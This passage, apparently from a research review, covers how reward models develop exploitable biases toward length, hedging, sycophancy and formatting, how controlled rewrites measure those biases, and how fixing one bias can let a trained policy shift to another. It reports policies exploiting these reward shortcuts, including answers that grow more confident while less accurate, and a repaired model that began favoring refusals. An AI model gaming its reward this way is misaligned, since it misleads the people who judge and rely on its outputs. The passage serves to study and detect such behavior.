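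A feature's name can also be too broad. When the researchers tested triple spacing on all 20 topics, it raised the average score on 13 and lowered it on 7. The effect ranged from +2.37 for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails, but the mean across topics was only 0.07, so an audit that pooled all the prompts would have found almost no effect. The reward model also favored lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of prompts. A useful catalogue therefore records the kind of prompt along with the feature.

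Entries can appear to contradict each other when they don't specify which prompts they apply to. He and colleagues summarized RM-Mistral's general preferences in 15 descriptions, including one that it favors direct answers with little digression and another that it favors answers that expand beyond the question. Both could be true for different prompts, but a developer couldn't act on either without knowing which prompts.

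Duplicates are a smaller problem, though they make a catalogue look more varied than it is. Three of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava kept for sentence pairs were versions of the same feature, words shared between the two sentences. In a set of film reviews, two lists of negative words matched exactly the same held-out examples. The method kept both because it merged patterns only if their descriptions were also similar.

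A pattern can also reflect a quirk of the prompts. In one part of RewardBench 2, the names of the Harry Potter houses were more common in preferred answers, with an odds ratio of 3.6. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute this to noise from a particular topic. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't remove such a pattern, because the standard tests treat every response as independent evidence even when many responses answer the same few prompts.

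Proposers also tend to find what their designers already had in mind. He and colleagues' instructions for generating explanations list length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation as possible shortcuts. At least three of the six suspected biases closely match items on that list. About a fifth of the explainer's training examples also came from datasets about known ways to exploit reward models. The six biases may be real, but finding them again is weak evidence that the method can discover unfamiliar ones. The agent that read training logs in the earlier rubric experiment similarly tended to attribute other problems to length.

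Starting from an explicit list of biases makes reward models easier to compare, because an open-ended search on each model would produce a different list. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests five reward models, including the one with the triple-spacing bias, for chosen types of bias. Three of the five share a training procedure but have different base models, so the results can show how a bias varies with the base model.

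Another approach is to look inside the models instead of asking a language model for ideas. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers then try to work out what each component responds to. *What's In My Human Feedback?*, by Movva and colleagues (2025), is one of several studies that use this technique to describe preference data or reward models. The technique can pick out a component before anyone has a word for it, although someone still has to name it. Wang and colleagues had less success with it in early experiments than with their own search. The discussion of *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* leaves open whether the technique works better than reading the responses that a reward model scores highly.

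## Testing suspected shortcuts with controlled edits

A feature that recurs in exploited outputs may have caused their high scores, or it may only have accompanied the actual cause, like the lists in the earlier example. A controlled edit can distinguish these cases, but it is hard to change one feature of a response without changing others.

### What the edit should measure

Bias strength is the average difference in reward between versions of a text with and without a feature. In a drug study, statisticians would call this an average treatment effect (ATE). A doctor can't observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a researcher testing a reward model can at least try to write the missing version of a text.

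Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, also consider the effect separately for responses that already have the feature (ATT, for "treated") and those that lack it (ATU, for "untreated"). If a share $p$ of responses have it, then

$$\mathrm{ATE} = p\,\mathrm{ATT} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{ATU}.$$

Adding a suspected feature to the reference policy's responses can affect the reward very differently from removing it from exploited outputs. Adding it is a better guide to whether the feature will start to spread, while removing it tests whether it contributed to the exploited outputs' high scores.

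Subtracting the average score of responses without a feature from the average score of responses with it takes less work than editing responses, but it can misestimate the feature's effect. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel. They then measured how much beginning with a vowel affected the scores of FsfairX-LLaMA3, a public reward model. The true effect should be about zero, but the difference in averages became more and more negative as they added typos.

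Comparing averages in unaltered data gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than careful editing did. The researchers suggest that much of the reported bias toward length may be an artifact of such comparisons. However, they told the rewriting model to make answers longer and change nothing else, so their edits mostly measured the effect of padding. A reward model unaffected by padding could still score long answers higher because they contain more information.

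Wang and colleagues also require a trusted judge to prefer the version without the feature, because a positive effect isn't necessarily a defect. This requirement can exclude real shortcuts. If a reward model picks the politer of two versions 80% of the time and people pick it 55% of the time, the reward model probably overvalues politeness even though people like it too.

### How an edit goes wrong

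Language models do most of the rewriting in these tests, and they tend to tidy the rest of the text too. In the film review experiment, GPT-4o was asked only to change how the review began, but it also corrected the typos. One misspelled review that began with a vowel scored −7.6, and its rewritten version scored −5.6. Someone who compared the two would attribute the two-point increase to removing the opening vowel.

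The same habit may have affected the tests by He and colleagues, in which adding a feature should raise a score and removing it should lower one. Polishing makes the first test easier to pass and the second harder. The explanations from 17 of their 18 trained explainers passed the first test more often than the second, usually by a few percentage points. Another possible reason is that it may be harder to remove a quality that runs through a whole answer than to add one.

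An edit can also change features other than its target. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates added length by expanding a short sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it also contains new facts and more technical language. Any of these changes could explain a higher score.

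Some edits produce text that nobody would write. When GPT-4o had to make neutral sentences sound negative, it turned a question about folding clothes into one about making them "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square". A reward model might give this a lower score because it is strange, not because it is negative. Unnatural edits can also hide an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that replacing sentences in a model's reasoning with handwritten ones, or with sentences from another model, had little effect on its later behavior, and that the model often ignored or quickly overwrote them. New sentences that the model itself generated in the same place changed its plans more often. A reward model only scores text, so these results may not apply to it.

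Automatic checks catch some of these problems. *VoirDire* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of LLM judges, accepts an edited pair only if it meets limits on word overlap and length. Such limits would reject an edit that doubled an answer's length but could easily miss a few corrected typos.

Another safeguard is a placebo, an edit that should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, and a language model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence, so the first figure is almost no evidence that the model responds to gender. They then added placebos to an earlier study of patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

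Bias strength is less vulnerable to this problem than a count of changed answers. It averages positive and negative differences, so random reactions to wording tend to cancel out over many pairs. A consistent preference for rewritten text would not cancel out, but paraphrasing responses without adding the feature would reveal it.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues deal with polishing by making sure that both versions have it. They rewrite the response to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature again, and compare the two rewritten versions. The original drops out of the comparison. Here is an invented example:

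| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Original, without the feature | 2.0 |
| Rewritten to add the feature | 3.1 |
| Rewritten again to remove it | 2.6 |

Comparing the first two rows gives a naive effect of 1.1 points, which includes the effect of rewriting. Neither the original nor the last version has the feature, but the last version scores 0.6 points more because it was rewritten. The corrected effect of the feature is therefore 3.1 − 2.6 = 0.5 points.

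To see when this works, let $s$ be the part of the score that rewriting doesn't affect and $b$ the effect of the feature. Let $u$ be the contribution of incidental qualities such as spelling in the original, $v_1$ their contribution after one rewrite and $v_2$ after two. The three scores are $s + u$, $s + b + v_1$ and $s + v_2$, so the estimates are

$$\text{naive} = b + (v_1 - u), \qquad \text{corrected} = b + (v_1 - v_2).$$

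The corrected estimate is right on average if $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same average. They may differ in any single example, so the method needs many pairs.

The correction can be large, as in one of the researchers' published samples. An answer about the history of shooting games, typed without capital letters, scored 0.117 with the reward model ArmoRM. A longer version with the capitals fixed scored 0.155, and when this version was shortened again, it scored 0.147. The apparent effect of length was 0.038 and the corrected effect was 0.007, so about four-fifths of the gain came from rewriting rather than from the added length.

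In the vowel test, the corrected estimate stayed near zero no matter how many typos the researchers added, while the naive estimate drifted. They ran a similar test with a classifier that judges only whether a review is positive. The corrected estimate for length again stayed near zero, even when most long reviews were positive. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions, one of which is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature. One sample breaks this assumption. When GPT-4o rewrote a cheerful sentence about vegetables to be negative, it changed "popular choices" to "unpopular choices", which introduced a false claim. The score fell from 0.109 to 0.090. Making the sentence positive again removed the false claim and raised the score to 0.107. The corrected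 estimate therefore still mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of truth, even though the text was rewritten twice.

Polish can also build up across rewrites. Suppose the first rewrite in the invented example added 0.4 points of polish and the second added another 0.2. The feature's true effect would be 0.7, so the corrected estimate of 0.5 would be too low.

The second assumption is that the incidental qualities change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. If typos lower the score more in a formal answer than in a casual one, for example, the estimated effect of formality will depend on how many typos the rewriter leaves.

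Wang and colleagues saved money by using the unedited response as the version without the feature, so the bias strengths in their catalogue are naive estimates in this sense. However, they told the rewriting models to leave existing mistakes alone, and an LLM grader gave the vast majority of their pairs 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary. Using several rewriting models guards against one model's quirks, but not against polishing that all the models do. Some estimates may instead be too low. For example, a third of the original responses about conspiracy theories already praised vigilance, so the edits could add little to them.

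### Flattery, fluff and fog

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewriting to compare reward models with people on five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from real users. A language model wrote the sycophancy questions, which included an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Most of the vagueness questions came from a set of research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a fault.

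GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature being tested, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature. Four reward models trained on the same public preference data scored both rewrites. Three people also chose between the rewrites by majority vote. For vagueness, three of the researchers made this choice because it required expertise.

The study measured skew and miscalibration for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

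The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Their skew toward vague answers was about 61%, also far above people's. They chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people did so at about the same rate, so this preference wasn't a bias. Across the models and features, miscalibration averaged 39.4%.

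A high miscalibration rate doesn't show that a reward model overvalues a feature. On sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people on 40.6% of pairs even though they chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. Two judges who each chose the agreeable version half the time, for unrelated reasons, would disagree on half the pairs.

The human votes were also noisy. The researchers counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 67%. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, so only about one pair in six was unanimous, compared with the one in four expected if all three people had voted at random. Noise in the human votes therefore probably explains some of the apparent disagreement on length.

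The edits also changed more than the intended feature. In the published example of vagueness, the vague answer is a series of labeled points and the specific one is ordinary prose. A reward model that favors structure might therefore score the vague answer higher. The instructions for weakening a feature did more than reverse the first edit. For jargon, they called for language that a non-expert could easily understand, so the test compared a technical answer with a deliberately simple one. The preference for a technical answer over an ordinary one could be smaller.

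To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response had the feature. GPT-4o added the feature to the response people had rejected, and the researchers kept that response labeled as worse. They trained each reward model further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes with a few hundred ordinary examples. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

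| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed. Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The estimates for structure and sycophancy got worse, though chance could explain both changes. Every new training pair put the feature in the worse answer, which trains the reward model to value that feature less. This is a mistake when the model already values the feature about as much as people do, so the comparison with people has to come before the retraining to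 show which features need correcting.

GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected response in each new training pair, so the reward models could have learned to recognize its rewriting instead of the features. Double rewriting makes the test results more convincing, because GPT-4o rewrote both versions in each test pair. But GPT-4o also added the features in both training and testing, so the repair might work less well on jargon from another writer.

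### Fixed phrases and known answers

*One Bias After Another* avoids some of these problems by using questions with known answers, so no one has to judge which response is better. It also makes many of its edits with fixed templates, such as putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. This leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, but it tests only one way of expressing doubt.

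Four of the five reward models in the study are recent, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa.

A reward model that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones should score a right answer highest when it is stated directly, followed by the same answer with a hedge, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. All five models violated this order. Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against a wrong one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On arithmetic questions, the Skywork model built on Llama scored a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

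To test the effect of length, the researchers took school arithmetic problems and compared an incorrect solution with a correct one, first in a concise version and then in a version nearly three times as long. The table shows how often the correct solution won. The last column is for the long version after the repair described below.

| Reward model | Concise | Long | Long, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
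| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance unless the correct solution was also much longer, so it was rewarding length. The newer models penalized length. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and the researchers conclude that this overcorrected. However, a small language model wrote the long solutions in a single rewrite, and any mistakes or clumsy explanations it introduced could account for some of the lost points. The researchers could have tested this by shortening the long solutions again and scoring the results.

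The reward models were also sensitive to the order of the options in a question. All five sometimes favored a wrong answer when the user suggested it, even on questions they answered correctly without the suggestion. The rate of this error ranged from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa.

The evidence for another bias, a preference for the style of particular language models, doesn't come from edits. For each of ten language models $m$, the researchers computed how probable it found a response, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine:

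$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{k\neq m}\, \frac{\log P_k(y\mid x)}{\mathrm{bytes}(y)}.$$

A high value means the response is more typical of $m$ than of the others. Over 4,800 responses, the correlations between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models favored text typical of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

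These correlations can't separate style from quality, because text typical of Qwen2.5-7B might be better. They also don't show that reward models favor text typical of their own base models, since the smallest Skywork model had a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with such text. A better test would be to rewrite responses in another model's style while preserving their content, if a rewriter could do that.

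### Removing a direction from the reward model

The repair in *One Bias After Another* changes the reward model's internal activity and requires no retraining. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and response as a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The researchers average $\mathbf{h}$ over responses with the feature and again over responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ associated with the feature. They then subtract the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along it:

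$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, two responses whose representations differ only along $\mathbf{p}$ receive the same score. If the final layer computes the score as $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ plus a constant, as is common, the repair changes each score by $-\alpha\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{p})$. The repair also removes anything useful that the model represents along $\mathbf{p}$.

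The repair worked well for hedging. The average penalty of 22.6 points fell to about zero, and the reward models still usually scored a direct answer higher when they had ranked the options correctly. The repair also helped with length in most cases and with the order of options in some. Applying the repairs for length, hedging and order together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%.

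A further test of the length repair measured the correlation between length and reward within prompts, because best-of-n selection compares only responses to the same prompt. An earlier method, which corrects for length using a relationship fitted across all prompts, cut the average overall correlation on a set of general requests from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, the average correlation after that correction was 0.116, slightly higher than the 0.10 with no correction. The repair, which removes the length direction, lowered the within-prompt average to 0.04. On arithmetic problems, it raised the accuracy of best-of-64 selection from 62.1% to 62.8%.

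The repair reduced sycophancy, but it also reduced helpful agreement. On one set of questions, the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions fell from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the model was wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it accepted the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The researchers conclude that the reward model represents harmful and helpful agreement in much the same way, so removing one direction weakens both.

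### Remaining doubts

Editing only one feature can miss an effect that depends on another. Suppose a reward model adds one point when an answer has both a precise number and a named source, but none when it has only one. The average effect of adding a number then equals the share of answers that already name a source. If that share is 5% in the audit distribution and 80% in the policy-induced distribution, the effect is 0.05 points in the first, which most audits would miss, and 0.8 points in the second. A researcher can reduce this problem by editing optimized outputs as well as ordinary ones and testing suspicious features together. Testing two features together requires four versions of each response, and ten features make 45 pairs, so nobody can test every combination of a long list. Features may also be linked in the policy's writing, as Lamparth and colleagues found when they studied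 length and sycophancy.

The trusted judge may share the reward model's bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their pairs to three LLM judges, which chose the more sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. If one of these had been the trusted judge, a reward model that strongly favored sycophancy would have passed. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, but they can't be used to decide how much warmth or detail a response should have. People are a better standard for that, although they may also prefer an agreeable answer to a useful one.

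Even a confirmed bias may never appear in a trained policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and neither Reber and colleagues nor *One Bias After Another* trained policies to test it. Triple spacing raised the reward by about one point on political questions, but none of the sampled responses used it. Suppose it occurs in one in ten million responses before training. At $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point bonus multiplies its odds by about 7, so it would still be too rare to notice. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 485 million, and the optimal policy would use triple spacing in 98% of its responses. A real policy would have to produce it by chance before training could reinforce it. Wang and colleagues still recommend testing for such biases because it is hard to predict which ones will emerge during training.

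## What happens when a diagnosed shortcut is removed

Removing a suspected shortcut and optimizing again further tests the diagnosis. If the shortcut was making the outputs worse, a policy optimized against the repaired reward model should write better responses, with no new distortion. If the responses are no better, the diagnosis may have been wrong, the correction may have been too strong, or the policy may have shifted to another feature that the reward model overvalues. Lamparth and colleagues call this last outcome reward bias substitution, and argue that the usual tests of a repair can't detect it.

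### What a correction subtracts

Suppose a researcher measures several features of every response, such as its length, how confident it sounds and how far it agrees with the user. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's linear reliance on these features as the coefficients of the linear formula that best predicts its scores:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aud}}[\Phi\Phi^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{aud}}[\Phi\, r].$$

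Here $\Phi$ is the list of feature values for a response, and the averages run over the audit distribution, the fixed set of test responses. The coefficient $g_i$ estimates how many points one more unit of feature $i$ is worth when the other features stay the same. The standard correction subtracts that amount:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Refitting the formula to the corrected scores gives feature $i$ a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on the responses used to fit it will therefore always find that it worked. But a policy trained against $r'$ writes different responses (the policy-induced distribution), and the coefficients can be different on those responses.

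The correction also depends on which audit responses the developer uses. In one simulated example, the reward contains both length and the square of length, so very short answers also score well. With audit responses of average length, the estimated reliance on length is 1.0. With audit responses 1.5 standard deviations shorter, it is −1.4, so the same procedure adds points for length instead of subtracting them. Subtracting points lowers the optimized policy's true reward by 0.10, while adding them raises it by 0.14.

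### Four outcomes with the same test scores

Lamparth and colleagues judge a repair by comparing a policy optimized against the original reward model with one optimized against the repaired model. They check whether the true reward rose and whether any other spurious feature changed. They call a feature spurious if the true reward doesn't depend on it once the other listed features are fixed.

Their proof that these questions can't be answered from an audit set uses a small example with three features, which can be called length, confidence and accuracy. The reward model adds them up with equal weight, but people care only about accuracy. In the audit set, the features are unrelated. The repair removes length from the sum, leaving confidence plus accuracy.

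In this example, four reference policies differ only in how the length of their answers correlates with the other two features. When features are normally distributed, KL-penalized training raises each feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, average accuracy rises by 1 plus its correlation with length under the original reward model, and by exactly 1 under the repaired one. The repair therefore changes average accuracy by the negative of that correlation, and average confidence by the negative of confidence's correlation with length.

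| Length's correlation with accuracy | Length's correlation with confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Improvement, but another feature shifted |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Removing the bonus for length helps if a policy's long answers tend to be less accurate, but hurts if they tend to be more accurate, because the bonus was then favoring better answers. The audit set, the reward model and the repair are the same in all four cases, so every score computed from them is also the same, including accuracy, win rates and linear reliance. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every audit response.

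The word "substitution" is misleading in the third row, because confidence falls there. The definition counts a change in another spurious feature in either direction. If the correlation between length and confidence were negative, confidence would rise by the same amount, and the proof would still work.

The proof shows that an audit can fail this way, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimized policies against each. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of PPO. Audit scores are therefore useful for comparing reward models of very different quality, but the experiment did not test repairs.

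The proof also requires that the audit responses not come from the reference policy. If they do, and the developer knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of the optimized policy's outputs. This works badly for rare features, because an audit set of 1,000 samples has a 90% chance of missing a feature found in 0.01% of responses.

Rankings also don't show how much a correction changes the spread of the scores. Changing the spread affects the policy as changing $\beta$ would. Removing a feature can even widen the spread if that feature had been offsetting others. In one of the researchers' examples, the average squared score rises from 1.25 to 2. They recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after any correction.

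A developer can tell which outcome occurred by measuring the true reward and the other spurious features on the two optimized policies, because the changes in these quantities define the outcomes. This needs only the two policies, so it also works for training methods without a separate reward model. But it assumes that the developer can measure the true reward and has listed every spurious feature that matters.

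### A length penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They used GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt, to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the triple-spacing bias. They subtracted $\lambda$ points per 100 tokens from each score, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 4 or 8, and trained four policies with different random seeds at each setting.

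After 600 training steps, the researchers asked each policy 1,000 trivia questions and had it state the probability that each answer was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers. They also tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and checked how often each policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
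|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Correct answers abandoned under pressure | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

With the penalty of 8, answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy made more errors and became slightly more confident. Without a penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause these changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the repair had worked.

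The researchers suggest that a length penalty discourages phrases expressing doubt because they add words, and that reward models already tend to score such phrases lower. This is plausible but explains only part of the result. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, and 15 points of that increase came from lower accuracy. The researchers did not test whether the reward model relied more on confidence when scoring the optimized responses, or whether the policies refused more questions. The evidence is therefore stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a shift in optimization from length to confidence. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy at the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%.

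The penalty of 8 was also stronger than needed to correct the diagnosed bias. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average answer, with no measurable harm to accuracy. The penalty of 4 returned answers to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. Lamparth and colleagues attribute this borderline significance to having only four seeds. Another possible explanation is that a penalty matched to the bias does little damage, and that the clear damage began when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length.

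Other experiments with length penalties had mixed results. Lamparth and colleagues cite one on three other language models in which the policies still got worse late in training, this time by refusing too cautiously, although nobody measured whether refusals were more common than without the penalty. In *side effects of length penalty in rl*, Luc Feron and a colleague penalized the length of reasoning while training two small models on mathematics. They found some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing they considered too concerning, and on one test the models' reasoning became a more faithful account of their answers. Mathematical answers can be checked, so a policy may gain less from sounding confident.

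### Two corrections under best-of-n selection

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the length correction mentioned in the previous section, which adjusts scores without retraining the reward model. It nearly removed the correlation between length and reward across prompts but not within them. Such a correction can fail when length and score rise together only because of differences between questions. Suppose harder questions get longer answers and higher scores, at a rate of one point per 100 tokens, but length makes no difference among answers to the same question. Subtracting one point per 100 tokens removes the overall correlation but penalizes longer answers to the same question.

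Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models and compared it with removing the length direction, the repair from *One Bias After Another*. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each of 512 general requests, and each reward model picked one per request. The table gives the average correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt. It also shows how often a judge that adjusts for length preferred the corrected model's choices to the uncorrected model's.

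| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after calibration | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

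After calibration, three of the five reward models went from favoring longer answers within a prompt to favoring shorter ones. On school arithmetic problems, all five ended up with the opposite error, favoring longer answers, and accuracy with the AllenAI model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The effects on the general requests were small, at most 1.8 percentage points in either direction for calibration. The correlations didn't predict these effects well, since the smallest Skywork model had both the largest remaining correlation and the best win rate after calibration. No other features were measured, so the two clear declines could be due to substitution or overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues also used the same calibration strength throughout without tuning it, although Huang and colleagues leave that setting adjustable. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, policies trained on calibrated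 rewards beat those trained on the original rewards by roughly 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate.

Removing the direction worked better overall, but it failed on the AllenAI model, which already slightly favored shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* and the re-test share several authors, so an independent comparison would be useful.

### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. They found that the true reward fell in at least one setting in five of the works, though the evidence for two of these comes from their own re-test. Twelve others reported better outputs after optimization but did not track enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not isolate the repair's effect on the quality of a policy's responses. None of the 30 measured confidence in the optimized responses.

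One of the five is a repair by Singhal and colleagues, who balanced their preference data so that longer answers did not win more often. On general questions, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. This suggests the reward model had learned little besides length, which supports the original diagnosis. On technical questions, the correlation also disappeared, and judges preferred the new policy to the ordinary one 57% of the time. On conversations, the correlation hardly moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and judges preferred the new policy only 44% of the time. Overcorrection is unlikely to explain that loss, since length still mattered nearly as much as before.

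A repair can do well on its own tests without showing whether it introduced a new distortion. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee trained a reward model on counterfactual pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policy trained against it wrote shorter answers and had a length-adjusted win rate of 37.2%, compared with 19.0% for the policy trained against the unrepaired model. This is good evidence of an improvement, but the reward model itself was tested only on pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer, so a model that penalized length too heavily would have passed easily. The win rate would reveal a new distortion only if the judge marked answers down for it, and a judge might well miss confident errors.

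Of the repairs in earlier sections, the retraining by Bukharin and colleagues was tested hardest, because they attacked each new reward model and trained policies against it. Amrhein and Sennrich selected translations again with their retrained COMET and found that the repair was incomplete. The judges retrained to reject empty openers were tested only on fixed strings, and the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned on edited pairs were tested only on fixed pairs and a benchmark. The repairs by He and colleagues were also tested on fixed benchmarks. None of these fixed tests could have revealed a new shortcut that replaced the old one only after optimization.

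A benchmark can sometimes expose a shift without any optimization. In one surveyed work, researchers tried to reduce a reward model's biases by giving less weight to some of the training pairs. Some of those pairs had taught the model to prefer a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. Accuracy on one set of harmless requests then fell by 44 percentage points, because the repaired model had started to favor refusals. The benchmark showed this only because it included that kind of request.

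### Checking a repair after optimization

Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimizing against the repaired reward model with at least two reference policies from different model families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They chose these features partly because they tend to be linked. In 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, responses that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement, although sycophancy did not clearly change in their training experiment. They found no reliable link between length and the same models' separate verdicts on who was at fault.

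No list of features can be complete, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that a clean result means only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured. Testing more features produces more false alarms, but the researchers did not correct for multiple tests because they considered a missed substitution worse than a false alarm. Their method compares only averages, so it would miss a policy that became more confident on some questions and less confident on others.

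The need for a true reward is harder to avoid, since a developer who could easily measure it wouldn't need a reward model. In practice someone has to choose a substitute, and that choice can determine whether a repair appears to do harm. In the length-penalty experiment, the repair looked damaging when measured by trivia accuracy but would have looked harmless if measured by multiple-choice accuracy.

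With a reasonable substitute, a developer can at least find out whether a correction was too strong. Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting several different fractions of the estimated reliance and optimizing again with each. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the feature may have carried real information about quality, or it may not have been causing harm.

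An even more direct check is to repeat the diagnosis after the repair. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) presents Dynalize, a method that identifies the behaviors a policy is exploiting during training and penalizes them. Its developers used the examples it had found to retrain the reward model, pairing each preferred response with a response to the same prompt that showed at least one exploited behavior. They then trained a policy against the new reward model. The policy's scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, much as before, and Dynalize identified mostly different behaviors from those it had found the first time.

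We would expect this change if the policy had substituted one shortcut for another, but chance could account for part of it. When Pang and colleagues repeated their translation experiment without any repair, the policies overused different words. Training a second policy against the original reward model would show how much the exploited behaviors vary from run to run.
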